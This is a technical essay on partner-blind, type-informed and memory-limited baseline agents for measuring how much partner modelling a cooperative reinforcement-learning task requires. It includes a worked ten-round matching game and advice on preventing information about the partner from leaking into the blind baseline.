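# Partner-blind, type-informed and memory-limited baseline agents for estimating how much partner modelling a task requires

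## The question and the three kinds of baseline agent

An agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Partner modelling means forming an internal estimate of another agent's skill, goal or habits. Researchers have found such estimates inside a number of trained agents, but how much partner modelling a task requires is a separate question. One way to answer it is to train comparison agents, or baselines, that differ only in what they can know about the partner, and compare how much reward each collects.

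In Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game that researchers use to study cooperation, two agents share a small kitchen and earn reward for each soup they deliver. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained an agent alongside partners of varying speed, some quick at filling the pot and slow at serving, others the reverse. The trained agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. It received no reward for working out how fast the partner was, yet a simple linear classifier could predict the partner's speeds from the agent's internal memory, with accuracy that improved as the game went on.

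Assigning jobs plausibly required knowing the partner's speed, since an agent delivers more soup if it gives the serving to a partner that serves quickly. The classifier's results don't establish this, because it also recovered some information about the partner's speed, though less accurately, from agents that had no say over the partner's job. And when Mon-Williams and colleagues made their own agent work faster in the same game, it settled on a way of playing that took no account of the partner.

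A newer kitchen agent raises the same doubt from another side. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found the partner's skill level in their agent's internal layer, but they had also trained the agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on the partner's next move. An agent with that extra assignment has a reason to track skill whether or not tracking it brings in more soup. (In this case the prediction probably did help, since scores with unfamiliar partners dropped without it.)

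To show that an agent encodes more about its partner than the task requires, we need to measure both what the agent encodes and what the task requires. Reward can provide the second measurement. If knowing the partner matters, an agent that has this knowledge should earn more reward than an otherwise identical agent that cannot get it.

### The basic terms

The agent under study is the ego agent. At each step of an episode, which is one game from start to finish, it receives an observation (what its inputs show of the environment) and then acts. Its history is the sequence of its observations and actions so far in the episode. Its policy is the rule that turns a history into a probability for each possible action. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on cooperation with unfamiliar partners, writes the history at step *t* as τ_t = (o_0, a_0, …, o_t) and the policy as π(a_t | τ_t).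 The return is the total reward of an episode, often discounted so that later rewards count slightly less.

The partner type is the hidden variable that determines how a partner behaves in an episode. In the kitchen it was a pair of speeds, one for each job; elsewhere it may be a goal or the identity of the partner's policy. The partner population is the set of partner types and the probability of drawing each one in an episode. Mon-Williams and colleagues gave each speed one of six values in training, which makes 36 types. A best response to a partner p is a policy π that maximises J(π, p), the expected return of π alongside p. Nobody can compute a best response exactly except in small games, so researchers usually approximate it by training an agent with that one partner.

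An environment is partially observable when the observation leaves out part of its state. For example, *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) used a night-time hunting game in which the agent could see only the cells next to its own. In the standard Overcooked kitchen, the agent can see every pot, counter and cook, but it still can't see the partner's type. A single frame may show the partner standing at the pot, but it cannot show whether that partner acts at every step or every ninth step. An agent needs memory to compare frames and find this out.

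Whether an agent has memory depends on its kind of neural network. A recurrent network updates an internal state with each new observation, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t), so an observation early in an episode can affect a much later action. A feed-forward network computes each action from the current input alone.

A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices of one training run, such as the network's starting weights. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce agents with very different habits. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents per kitchen layout, each with a copy of itself as partner. In the Coordination Ring layout, the agents scored 214 on average with their own copies and 96 with one another. When two such agents are paired with the same stranger, one may do far better than the other, even though neither has more information.

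### The agents in the comparison

The comparison starts from an ordinary learner, the full-history agent. It observes the partner, can remember the whole episode, and must work out the partner's type for itself. Each baseline is a version of this agent with something removed or added.

The partner-blind agent trains on the same task with the same partners but receives no observation of them. Over many thousands of episodes, it can still learn what partners are generally like and settle on the policy that does best across the population. It cannot tell which partner it has in a given episode, unless that information leaks in by another route. Its return estimates how well an agent can do by knowing about partners in general but nothing specific about its current partner.

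The type-informed agent receives the partner's true type as an additional input from the first step. In the kitchen, this input would be the two speeds. The agent doesn't have to spend time learning the partner's type, and its return estimates what full knowledge of the type is worth. Many papers call such an agent an oracle or a privileged agent.

Capped-memory agents observe the partner as the full-history agent does but retain only a limited amount of the past. An experimenter can set the limit at several levels and see where the return starts to fall. The extreme case is a feed-forward network, which retains nothing. Mon-Williams and colleagues included one to test whether their kitchens required memory.

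| Agent | What it sees of the partner | What it can remember | Does it receive the type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-blind | Nothing | The whole episode | No |
| Capped-memory | Whatever the task shows | A limited part of the past | No |
| Full-history | Whatever the task shows | The whole episode | No |
| Type-informed | Whatever the task shows | The whole episode | Yes |

If all four agents earn about the same reward, knowing the partner's type doesn't improve performance on the task, even if a classifier can detect the type from an agent's memory. If the type-informed agent earns far more than the partner-blind one, knowing the type helps, and the full-history agent's position between them indicates how much of that gain an agent can get when it has to discover the type during the task. Both interpretations assume that training has brought each agent close to the best it could do, which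 is a large assumption.

### Ad hoc teamwork

Most of these baselines come from research on ad hoc teamwork, which is cooperation with partners one has not trained or made plans with. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which tests language-model agents on this problem, traces the subject to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues posed it as a formal challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). Their opening example is a cyclist who falls and is badly hurt in a park abroad. The bystanders who run to help have the same goal, but none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and some have no common language. A good ad hoc teammate assesses the others and takes on the role the group lacks.

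Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, list the assumptions that define ad hoc teamwork. The agents have had no opportunity to coordinate beforehand. The learner cannot change its teammates' policies, although its actions may influence what they do. All the agents share an objective, though some teammates may also have private aims that do not conflict with it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, by contrast, designers train the whole team together, and the resulting agents often work well with each other but badly with strangers. Zero-shot coordination is closely related to ad hoc teamwork. Its agents train separately and first meet at the test, and the scores of 214 and 96 in Coordination Ring come from such a test.

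This setting suits measurement because the experimenter usually supplies the partners. An experimenter who built a partner knows its type and can give that type to one agent while withholding it from another. Many ad hoc teamwork methods start with an explicit list of types, each a possible policy, and have the agent update the probability of each type as it watches the partner act. Researchers have written types by hand and produced them by reinforcement learning. Mirsky and colleagues report that one group took its types from work that a large number of students produced for an assignment.

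### Judging a method and measuring a task

Researchers in the field built their baselines to find out which agent is better. For example, the evaluation procedure of Stone and colleagues samples a task and a competent team, removes one member, puts each of two candidate agents in the empty place in turn, and adds up the scores over many repetitions. The candidate with the higher total is the better team player. If the totals are equal, the candidates may be equally good at modelling their teammates, or the task may not reward modelling them, but ranking the candidates does not require distinguishing these explanations.

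Upper and lower baselines serve the same purpose. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) proposed a module that learns to reconstruct a partner's observations and actions from the ego agent's own. The paper compared this method with a lower baseline that had no such module and an upper baseline that received the partner's actual observations and actions during play. In all three games, the method performed closer to the upper baseline than to the lower, which is good evidence that it works.

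The same comparison would be misleading as a measure of how much partner modelling the games require. The lower baseline lacked the module, but it had a recurrent network and could still observe the partner, so most of the information was still available to it. The upper baseline received more than knowledge of the partner. In one game, each agent must go to the landmark of its own colour, but only the other agent can see that colour, so an agent that receives its partner's observations also receives its own goal.

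Other pairs of baselines have different faults for this purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues used an agent that knew the task and the teammate's behaviour in advance as an upper bound, and a random agent as a lower bound. *RecBayes* (2025) likewise tested its method alongside informed agents and a random policy. In the kitchen task, the informed agent of Ribeiro and colleagues cooked no more soup, within the margin of error, than their own method, which had to identify the teammate's role and generally did so in under 10 of the 75 steps. This is a good result for the method, but it suggests that knowing the role in advance was worth very little in this task, because the role was so quick to discover. It remains unclear whether the role mattered at all, and comparison with the random agent can't settle this because that agent lacks the ability to cook as well as any knowledge of its teammate.

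The quality of the upper baseline matters too. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) studied partners whose goals may or may not overlap with the ego agent's. Their oracle was a hand-written shortest-path rule with access to every agent's goals, and in some conditions the trained agents slightly outperformed it. This has little effect on a ranking of methods against the same oracle, but it would make an estimate of the value of knowing the goals unreliable, because the oracle did not make the best use of that knowledge. Trained references can have the same problem. *JaxAHT* reports that agents trained with many partners sometimes outscored the supposed best response, an agent trained only with the partner in question.

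An experimenter must hold more fixed to measure a task than to compare methods. A new method may bring a new network, a new training objective and extra data, and the comparison is still fair if its rivals get comparable resources. *JaxAHT*, for example, held training steps to a set budget and tried up to 140 settings per algorithm and task, because the choice of settings alone changed the scores a great deal. Measuring a task requires the same fairness, but the agents must also differ only in their information, and each must come near the best return that its information allows. Shortfalls do not cancel out. A badly trained partner-blind agent makes the task seem to require more partner modelling than it does, and a badly trained type-informed agent makes it seem to require less.

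In the standard kitchens, other weaknesses can easily be mistaken for a lack of partner knowledge. Gessler and colleagues suspected that agents failed with strangers largely because strangers led them into positions they had never practised. They still trained each agent only with its own copy, but started episodes from positions that mixed pairs had reached. The difference between scores with copies and scores with strangers fell from 61 to 8 in one layout and from 104 to 44 in another, but only from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) addresses the broader complaint that the usual benchmarks can mix coordination with other difficulties.

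The estimate also depends on the partners. If they are all identical, the ego agent has nothing to learn about any one of them, and the task will seem to require no partner modelling, whatever its rules are. A ranking of methods can still be valid when partners vary little, as long as every method faces the same ones. The estimate depends on the ego agent's abilities too, as the faster cook that ignored its partner showed. An estimate for a kitchen therefore applies to that layout, with those partners and an ego agent of that speed.

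## What the gaps in return measure

A trained agent's score estimates the best expected return that any agent with the same information could earn. Some facts about how this best return differs between the agents in the comparison follow from the definitions alone.

### The best return for each kind of information

Let θ be the partner's type and P(θ) its probability in the partner population. J(π, θ) is the expected return of a policy π alongside a partner of type θ. Over the whole population, the policy's expected return is

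J(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) J(π, θ)

An observation has a part that shows the partner and a part that shows everything else, such as the pots and the agent's own position. A partner-blind policy chooses each action from the history of everything else and of its own actions. A full-history policy also uses the part that shows the partner, and a type-informed policy uses θ as well. V_blind, V_full and V_type are the highest values of J(π) that a policy of each kind can reach. They always come in the same order:

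V_blind ≤ V_full ≤ V_type

This follows because a full-history agent can ignore what it sees of the partner and follow the best partner-blind policy, which earns V_blind. The best full-history policy must therefore earn at least V_blind. Similarly, a type-informed agent can ignore the type and follow the best full-history policy, so V_type is at least V_full. The argument doesn't depend on the rules of the task or the length of the episode.

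*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version for agents that must learn about an unknown environment. If one agent receives only a processed copy of what another agent knows, possibly with random noise added, its best expected return cannot exceed the other's, because the better-informed agent could do the same processing itself, noise included. A blurred or delayed view of the partner therefore allows no higher expected return than a clear and prompt one.

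The order holds for the best policies, but trained agents can violate it. If a trained type-informed agent scores below a trained full-history agent when partners follow the same rules in both cases, either training did not find the type-informed agent's best policy or the estimate contains sampling error, because knowing a partner's type cannot lower the best achievable return.

That proviso allows a partner to respond to what the ego agent does, which J(π, θ) already takes into account, but not to what the ego agent knows. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes a standard case where a player does respond to what the other knows. Two manufacturers with equal costs choose how much of the same good to produce. If they choose at the same time, they make the same profit. If one firm, the follower, sees the other's choice before making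 its own, and the leader knows this, the leader produces more and the follower's best reply is to produce less. When production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus the total quantity, the follower's profit drops from 1/9 to 1/16. The follower would earn more if the leader expected it to ignore what it saw, but the leader has no reason to expect that. Ad hoc teamwork normally excludes this problem, since the learner cannot change its teammates' policies, but a partner that keeps learning while the ego agent trains would bring it back.

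Capped-memory agents fit only partly into the order. Their best return cannot exceed V_full, and it cannot fall when the experimenter extends their memory. But it can be higher or lower than V_blind, because the blind agent cannot see the partner and the capped agent cannot remember the distant past. In the matching game below, an agent that remembers one partner move earns 7.88 and a blind agent earns 5.00. The blind agent does better in a task where a light at the start of an episode shows which of two doors hides a reward of 1, and the agent then walks down a narrow corridor to the doors while its partner stands idle. A blind agent remembers the light and always earns 1, while an agent without memory sees its partner but has to guess the door, and earns 0.5 on average.

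An experimenter can restore the order by capping only the agent's memory of its partner, because the capped agent can then do everything that the partner-blind agent can.

### The three gaps

The three gaps are differences between these best returns:

- total gap = V_type − V_blind
- achievable gap = V_full − V_blind
- inference gap = V_type − V_full

The total gap is the sum of the achievable gap and the inference gap, and none of the three can be negative. The achievable gap is how much return an agent can gain by observing its partner when it isn't told the partner's type. The inference gap is how much return it still loses because it has to work out the type itself.

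Part of that loss is reward that the agent misses while it is still ignorant. Another part may be reward that it gives up on purpose to gain information. An agent in a kitchen might hand its partner a plate earlier than it otherwise would to see how fast the partner serves. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) examines this trade between two players who each hold information about the other, and notes that a player will give something up now only if it expects information worth at least as much in return.

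The inference gap is also closely related to the minimum Bayesian regret in learning theory. Gouverneur and colleagues define this regret as the best expected reward when the environment's parameters are known, minus the best expected reward when the agent must learn from experience. If we replace the parameters with the partner's type, this is the inference gap. They stress that it does not depend on any algorithm, so it describes the difficulty of the problem and not the weakness of a particular learner. A footnote in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) mentions that the difference disappears when the agent is certain of the true model from the start. This condition holds when the partner population has a single type.

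The total gap can be large even when the inference gap is small, because the partner's type may be quick to discover and knowing it may still raise return a great deal. The cooking results of Ribeiro and colleagues did not rule this out.

### A ten-round matching game

The best returns are easy to compute in a very small game. The partner is type L or type R with equal probability. In each of 10 rounds, it picks left or right, choosing its own side with probability 0.9 regardless of earlier rounds. The ego agent picks at the same time and earns 1 if the two picks match. After each round, an agent that observes the partner sees the partner's pick. The partner-blind agent sees neither the pick nor its own reward, because the reward would reveal the pick.

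The type-informed agent always picks the side the partner usually picks, so it matches with probability 0.9 in every round and earns 10 × 0.9 = 9.00. To the blind agent, left and right are equally likely in every round, so it earns 10 × 0.5 = 5.00 whatever it does.

The remaining agents have to guess the type from the moves they remember. If a guess is right with probability q, picking the guessed side produces a match with probability

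0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The best guess is the side the partner has picked more often, or either side if there is a tie. The agent loses nothing by acting on its best guess in every round, since its own pick affects neither the partner nor what the agent sees.

After one move, the guess is right with probability 0.9. A second move doesn't improve on this, because if it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the agent has a tie and no reason to change its guess. After three moves, the majority is right if the partner picked its own side at least twice, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. The same calculation for longer histories gives the rest of the table.

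| Partner moves remembered | Probability of guessing the type | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.972 | 0.878 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.991 | 0.893 |
| 7 or 8 | 0.997 | 0.898 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

An agent that remembers only the partner's latest move (and none of its own earlier picks, which it could otherwise use as notes) has no move to use in round 1 and one in each of the other nine rounds, so it earns 0.5 + 9 × 0.82 = 7.88. An agent that remembers the latest three moves has none in round 1, one in round 2, two in round 3 and three from round 4 on, so it earns 0.5 + 2 × 0.82 + 7 × 0.8776 = 8.28. The full-history agent gains one move each round and has nine in the last, so it earns 0.5 + 2 × (0.82 + 0.8776 + 0.8932 + 0.8978) + 0.8993 = 8.38.

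The total gap is therefore 9.00 − 5.00 = 4.00, the achievable gap is 8.38 − 5.00 = 3.38, and the inference gap is 9.00 − 8.38 = 0.62. Most of the inference gap, 0.40 of the 0.62, comes from the first round, when the agent has seen nothing and skill at modelling partners cannot help. Rounds 2 and 3 add another 0.16. Long memory adds little in this task. An agent that remembers a single move gains 2.88 of the achievable 3.38, and one that remembers three gains 3.28.

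### The value of a clairvoyant

Decision theorists call this kind of difference the expected value of perfect information. It is the best expected result for someone who will learn an uncertain quantity before acting, minus the best expected result for someone who must act without learning it. Howard developed the idea in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). He imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal the quantity for a fee, and asks how high a fee would be reasonable.

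His example is a company that bids for a contract. The company doesn't know its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, or the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. If the clairvoyant reveals the company's own cost, expected profit rises to 28/96. If he reveals the rival bid, it rises to 54/96, because the company can now bid just below its rival, or stay out when the rival's bid is below its own expected cost. Information about the rival's bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as information about the company's own cost, though the rival's bid varies over a range only twice as wide. Howard explains that the company can do much more with information about the rival's bid, since that bid determines who gets the contract.

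In the matching game, the total gap equals the expected value of perfect information about the type. An agent that cannot see its partner should be willing to give up to 4.00 points to learn the type before round 1. An agent that can see its partner should give up no more than 0.62, the inference gap, because it would find out some of this information anyway.

In other tasks, the total gap may exceed the return that the blind agent would gain from learning the type. Unlike the blind agent, the type-informed agent both knows the type and sees the partner, and seeing the partner can help even when the type is known. Suppose that every partner in a kitchen has the same type and moves at random. There is no type to discover, so the inference gap is zero. But an agent that can't see the partner will keep bumping into it, so the total gap is positive. That gap measures the value of seeing where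 the partner is, not a need to model the partner's type. This complication doesn't arise in the matching game, because an agent that knows the type gains nothing from watching the partner's earlier picks.

The achievable gap corresponds to the value of imperfect information, where the decision maker receives only a clue to the uncertain quantity. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, extended this to problems in which an agent acts repeatedly and receives a new observation after each action. Wei proves that an agent that plans to use its future observations can always expect at least as much return as one that plans as if no more would come.

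Wei then lets both agents observe, so that they differ only in how they plan, and this comparison measures something different. In the matching game, an agent that plans as if it would see nothing more, but updates its guess whenever it does see something, earns the full 8.38 because it never has to give up reward to observe its partner. The partner-blind agent never observes its partner, so its shortfall of 3.38 is the value of those observations. Unlike in Wei's first comparison, the partner-blind agent in a kitchen still sees the pots and counters and can plan around them.

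In practice, Howard used the clairvoyant mainly to set an upper limit on the value of information. No survey or experiment about a quantity can be worth more than learning the quantity outright, so the company in his example should hire cost experts only if they charge well under 1/96. The total gap sets the same kind of limit for partner modelling. If it is small, no method of modelling partners can add much to the return of a well-trained blind agent. A large gap may be a loose bound, which experimenters have ways of tightening.

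### When the total gap is zero

A type-informed agent can play a best response to every type, so its best return is the average, over the population, of the highest return possible with each type. A blind agent can match that average only if it gets the highest return with every type that occurs, because it cannot make up a shortfall with one type by exceeding the maximum with another. So the total gap is zero exactly when one policy available to the blind agent is a best response to every type with positive probability.

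The types may still move very differently, and the best return may be high with some and low with others. All that matters is whether the ego agent has a reason to act differently with them. *Strategic Information Exchange* similarly holds that information one player has about another is valuable only if learning it might change the other's best action.

*Who Needs to Know?* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2023) presents a theory of which facts about a partner matter for coordination. For example, a driver needs to know which side of the road other drivers use, but not where they are going. The paper defines two partners as strategically equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both. This relation sorts all possible partners into classes. An agent that knows its partner's class can determine all of its best responses without knowing anything else about the partner.

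Earning the best return is less demanding, because an agent needs only one best response, not the entire set. A small game from Lauffer and colleagues shows the difference. The ego agent chooses A or B, the partner chooses C, D or E, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

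Suppose one partner always plays C and another plays C or D with equal probability. With the constant partner, A earns 1 and B earns 0, so A is the only best response. With the mixed partner, A and B both earn 0.5 on average, so both are best responses. The two sets of best responses differ, and the partners belong to different classes, but A is in both sets. If the two partners are equally common, a blind agent that always plays A earns 0.75 on average, and so does an agent that receives the partner's type, so the total gap is zero.

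If we add a third partner that always plays D and make all three equally common, no single action is best against all of them, although the mixed partner shares best response A with one of the others and B with the other. The blind agent earns 0.50 whichever action it chooses, and the type-informed agent earns 0.83. Checking that the types share best responses two at a time is therefore not enough.

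In this game, an agent never needs to know whether its partner always plays C or always plays E. Both partners are in the same class, since A is the only best response to either. If a classifier could tell from an agent's memory which of the two the agent was playing with, it would have found information that the agent doesn't need for earning reward.

The second difference between the two conditions, which matters more in practice, is that the best responses in this theory may depend on watching the partner. Lauffer and colleagues analysed a version of the Coordination Ring kitchen in which the cooks earn a reward once an onion and a tomato are in the same pot. They considered only partners that play an equilibrium, where neither cook could do better by changing its own policy. All of these partners fell into a single class, and Lauffer and colleagues conclude that neither cook needs to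 know anything about the other's policy in advance. But this is because each cook can see the other and adapt as it goes. With a single class, the full-history agent can play a best response from the start, so the inference gap is zero. A blind agent might not be able to do the same, so the total gap may be large.

Their result also doesn't conflict with the scores of 214 and 96 that trained agents obtained in a kitchen of that name. Those agents did not play perfectly, and their partners could act in ways that no equilibrium partner would.

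Another of their kitchens shows how much can depend on seeing the partner. Two cooks must make a soup in 7 steps, and the onion has to go into the pot exactly one step after the tomato. When the cooks can see each other, there are two classes of partner, which differ in who takes which vegetable, and both cooks can wait a moment to see what the other reaches for. When the pot blocks their view, there are six classes, because the cooks can no longer settle the timing by watching and must also agree in advance whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6.

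In experiments, a gap will rarely be exactly zero, so a looser grouping of partners may be more useful. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) proposes three ways to reduce the number of models that one agent keeps of another. The first merges models that lead to the same behaviour. The second merges models that may lead to different behaviour but whose outcomes the modelling agent likes equally well. The third merges models whenever the loss from confusing them is below a small fixed threshold. An experimenter who decides in advance how small a gap counts as negligible applies a similar standard to a whole population.

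### Why a gap is not a number of bits

A large gap does not necessarily mean that the task requires a lot of information about the partner, because reward and information have different units and neither determines the other. Howard's paper opens with the example of losing all your money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper. If the two events are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense, because Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities, not on consequences.

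In the matching game, the type is one bit because it has two equally likely values. If each match earned 10 points instead of 1, the total gap would grow from 4.00 to 40.00, but the type would still be one bit. If the partner also wore a red or blue hat, chosen at random, a type that included the hat would be two bits, but the gap would not change.

Even within one game, return does not rise in proportion to information. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the average reduction in uncertainty. The partner's first move provides 0.53 bits about its type, and the first two moves together provide 0.74. The second move therefore adds 0.21 bits, but it does not raise the expected reward in round 3, where the probability of a match is still 0.82. It raises expected reward only once the agent has seen a third move and can follow the majority. Howard's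 bidding problem has the same feature. Knowing the cost is worth 1/96 and knowing the rival bid is worth 27/96, but knowing both is worth 29/96, more than the sum.

Most theorems that connect bits with reward give limits, not conversions. Gouverneur and colleagues derive upper bounds on the minimum Bayesian regret from quantities such as entropy, which measures uncertainty. One of these bounds applies to the matching game. For rewards between 0 and 1, it equals √(½HT), where T is the number of rounds and H is the entropy of the best action, here the natural logarithm of 2. This comes to 1.86, three times the actual inference gap of 0.62. If the partner picked its own side with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the bound would still be 1.86, although the total gap would be only 1.00. *On Bits and Bandits* (2024) derives bounds in both directions, including a lower bound on the worst-case loss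 of an agent that may gather only a limited number of bits, but a worst-case bound doesn't determine how much a bit is worth in a particular kitchen.

Bertschinger and colleagues recount that economists tried early on to value information by Shannon's measure and mostly gave up. Radner and Stiglitz objected to any single number for the amount of information, because it would rank all sources, and a higher-ranked source could still be worth less to a given decision maker. In special cases such as Kelly gambling, where a gambler's wealth is multiplied in each round, the value of information is proportional to its quantity, but few cooperative tasks reward their agents that way.

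We therefore cannot tell whether an agent knows more than its task requires by subtracting a gap in return from the number of bits that a classifier recovers from the agent's memory. A gap of zero shows that information about the partner does not increase return. If the gap is positive, we need a further step, such as a comparison with capped-memory agents, to find out how much information the task requires.

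### The gap belongs to a task and a partner population

The definition of every best return includes P(θ), so changing the partners changes the gaps even if the rules of the task stay the same. The table below shows by how much in the matching game. The top row is the original game. In the middle row, the partners pick their own side with probability 0.6. In the bottom row, they are as consistent as in the original, but 90% of them are type L.

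| Partner population | Blind | Full history | Type-informed | Total gap | Achievable gap | Inference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half L, half R; own side 0.9 | 5.00 | 8.38 | 9.00 | 4.00 | 3.38 | 0.62 |
| Half L, half R; own side 0.6 | 5.00 | 5.30 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 90% L, 10% R; own side 0.9 | 8.20 | 8.78 | 9.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

With the less consistent partners, knowing the type helps much less, because even an agent that knows it will often fail to match. The type is also harder to discover, so the inference gap grows slightly while the total gap shrinks, and an agent that has to discover the type cannot close most of the total gap that remains. With the lopsided population, the blind agent can earn 8.20 by picking left every time. The game therefore requires little knowledge of the partner with this population but much more with the original one, and a researcher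 who tested only one of them would reach a conclusion that is correct for that population but not for the other.

The inference gap's share of the total gap also depends on the length of the episode, even when the partners and payoffs stay the same. In a single round, an agent cannot observe its partner before acting, so the achievable gap is zero and the inference gap is the entire total gap of 0.40. In 100 rounds with the original partners, the total gap is 40.00, but the inference gap stays below 0.63, less than 2% of the total, because the agent is nearly certain of its partner's type after the first ten rounds.

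## Agents that cannot observe their partner

In the matching game, the partner-blind agent saw neither its partner's picks nor its own rewards. The rewards had to be hidden because an agent that remembers its own picks and rewards can work out every partner move. Such an agent earns 8.38, the same as the full-history agent, instead of 5.00. An experimenter who forgot to hide the rewards would measure an achievable gap of zero instead of 3.38 and wrongly conclude that watching the partner doesn't help in this game.

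A brief leak can distort the baseline nearly as much. An agent that sees its reward only in round 1 still earns 7.88, the same as an agent that remembers one partner move. Kitchen environments have more leaks than this game, and most are harder to close.

### Where information about the partner gets in

To build a partner-blind agent, the experimenter first lists everything that reaches the agent's policy during an episode. This includes each part of the observation, any past action or reward that the network takes as an input, any list of legal actions that the environment supplies, and anything the network retains from earlier episodes. The experimenter then checks whether each item could depend on the partner's type.

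In a kitchen task, an experimenter can easily hide the partner's position, the direction it faces and the object it carries, but not its effects on the kitchen. An agent that sees the pot can count the steps between onions and learn how fast its partner works almost as well as if it had watched. Hiding the pot would close this leak, but it would also remove information the agent needs to cook with any partner, so its return would fall for a reason unrelated to partner modelling. The experimenter can hide the pot from every agent in the comparison, which is fair but changes the task. If the pot stays visible, the gap in return between agents that see their partner and agents that don't measures the benefit of seeing the partner when its effects are already visible. That gap can't be larger than it would be without the leak.

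An agent can detect collisions without a sensor for them. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in unfamiliar virtual houses with no input except the goal and their own position and heading. A linear classifier could predict from an agent's memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the agent's last action had caused a collision, where guessing would give 50%. An agent that tries to walk forward and hardly moves can infer that it hit something. In those houses the obstacle was part of the building, but in a kitchen where two cooks cannot stand in the same cell, it may be the partner. A blind agent that knows where the counters are can therefore locate its partner by walking into it. To prevent this, the experimenter has to let cooks pass through each other, and the same rule must apply to the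 sighted agents.

Timing leaks information about the partner whenever the partner affects when something happens. If an episode ends as soon as the team finishes its work, an agent that is still playing after 300 steps has evidence that its partner is slow. A fixed episode length prevents this. The order of training episodes can also leak information. If partners come up in a fixed rotation and the network keeps its memory between episodes, the agent can predict who comes next, so the experimenter should draw each partner at random and clear the memory before each episode.

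Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found in *SMACv2* that a list of legal actions can leak hidden information. In one of their StarCraft battles, an enemy was supposed to be visible only to the first team member that spotted it. But the game also gave each agent a list of its available actions, which included attacking an enemy only when that enemy was within range. Hiding the enemies made little difference to the results until the researchers removed the list. They suspected that agents had learned to favour attacks at all times and let the list rule out the impossible ones. A kitchen that lists legal moves would similarly reveal an adjacent partner if stepping into the partner's cell is illegal.

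Information that only the training procedure uses is not a leak. Many algorithms train a second network, called a critic, which estimates future reward to help adjust the policy but is not used to choose actions after training. The critic can receive information about the partner while the policy still cannot identify its partner.

### Checking for leaks

After removing the inputs that show the partner, the experimenter retrains the agent from scratch, records everything the agent receives over many episodes, and trains a classifier to predict the partner's type from those records. If the classifier does better than chance, the remaining inputs still leak information about the partner's type.

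Chance here means the score from always naming the most common type. In the version of the matching game where 90% of partners are type L, a classifier can be right 90% of the time without any information about the particular partner. In small samples, measures of dependence also often come out above zero even for unrelated variables. To correct for this, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, computed the same measure on the shuffled data, and counted a result only if it exceeded the shuffled average. (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, and a Dec-POMDP is the standard formal model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation.) In a leak check, the experimenter can similarly shuffle the partner types among the episodes and retrain the classifier for comparison.

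The classifier should read whole episodes and have a memory at least as good as the agent's, since a single frame doesn't reveal a partner's speed. It is also useful to include records from an agent that explores widely. An agent that stays in its own corner never bumps into its partner, so its records would seem to contain no information about the partner, even though a more adventurous agent could exploit collisions.

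A positive result doesn't show how much harm the leak does, because the classifier may have recovered information that is useless for the task, such as the colour of the partner's hat. To measure the harm, the experimenter has to train the agent with and without the leak and compare the returns.

### Deleting, zeroing and replaying

An experimenter can delete the partner's part of the observation, set it to zero, or replace it with a recording from another episode. Deletion is the most certain way to remove the information, but it changes the size of the network, so the same training seed no longer produces the same starting weights. Zeroing keeps the network the same size, and an input that is always zero carries no information. An agent trained with that input from the start learns to ignore it.

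Zeroing is riskier for an agent that has already trained with normal inputs, because it may interpret zeros as a partner standing in the top left corner with empty hands, or as no partner at all. A recording avoids this because the agent still sees a partner moving normally. The experimenter must choose the recording without regard to the current partner, because a recording of a partner of the same type would reveal the type.

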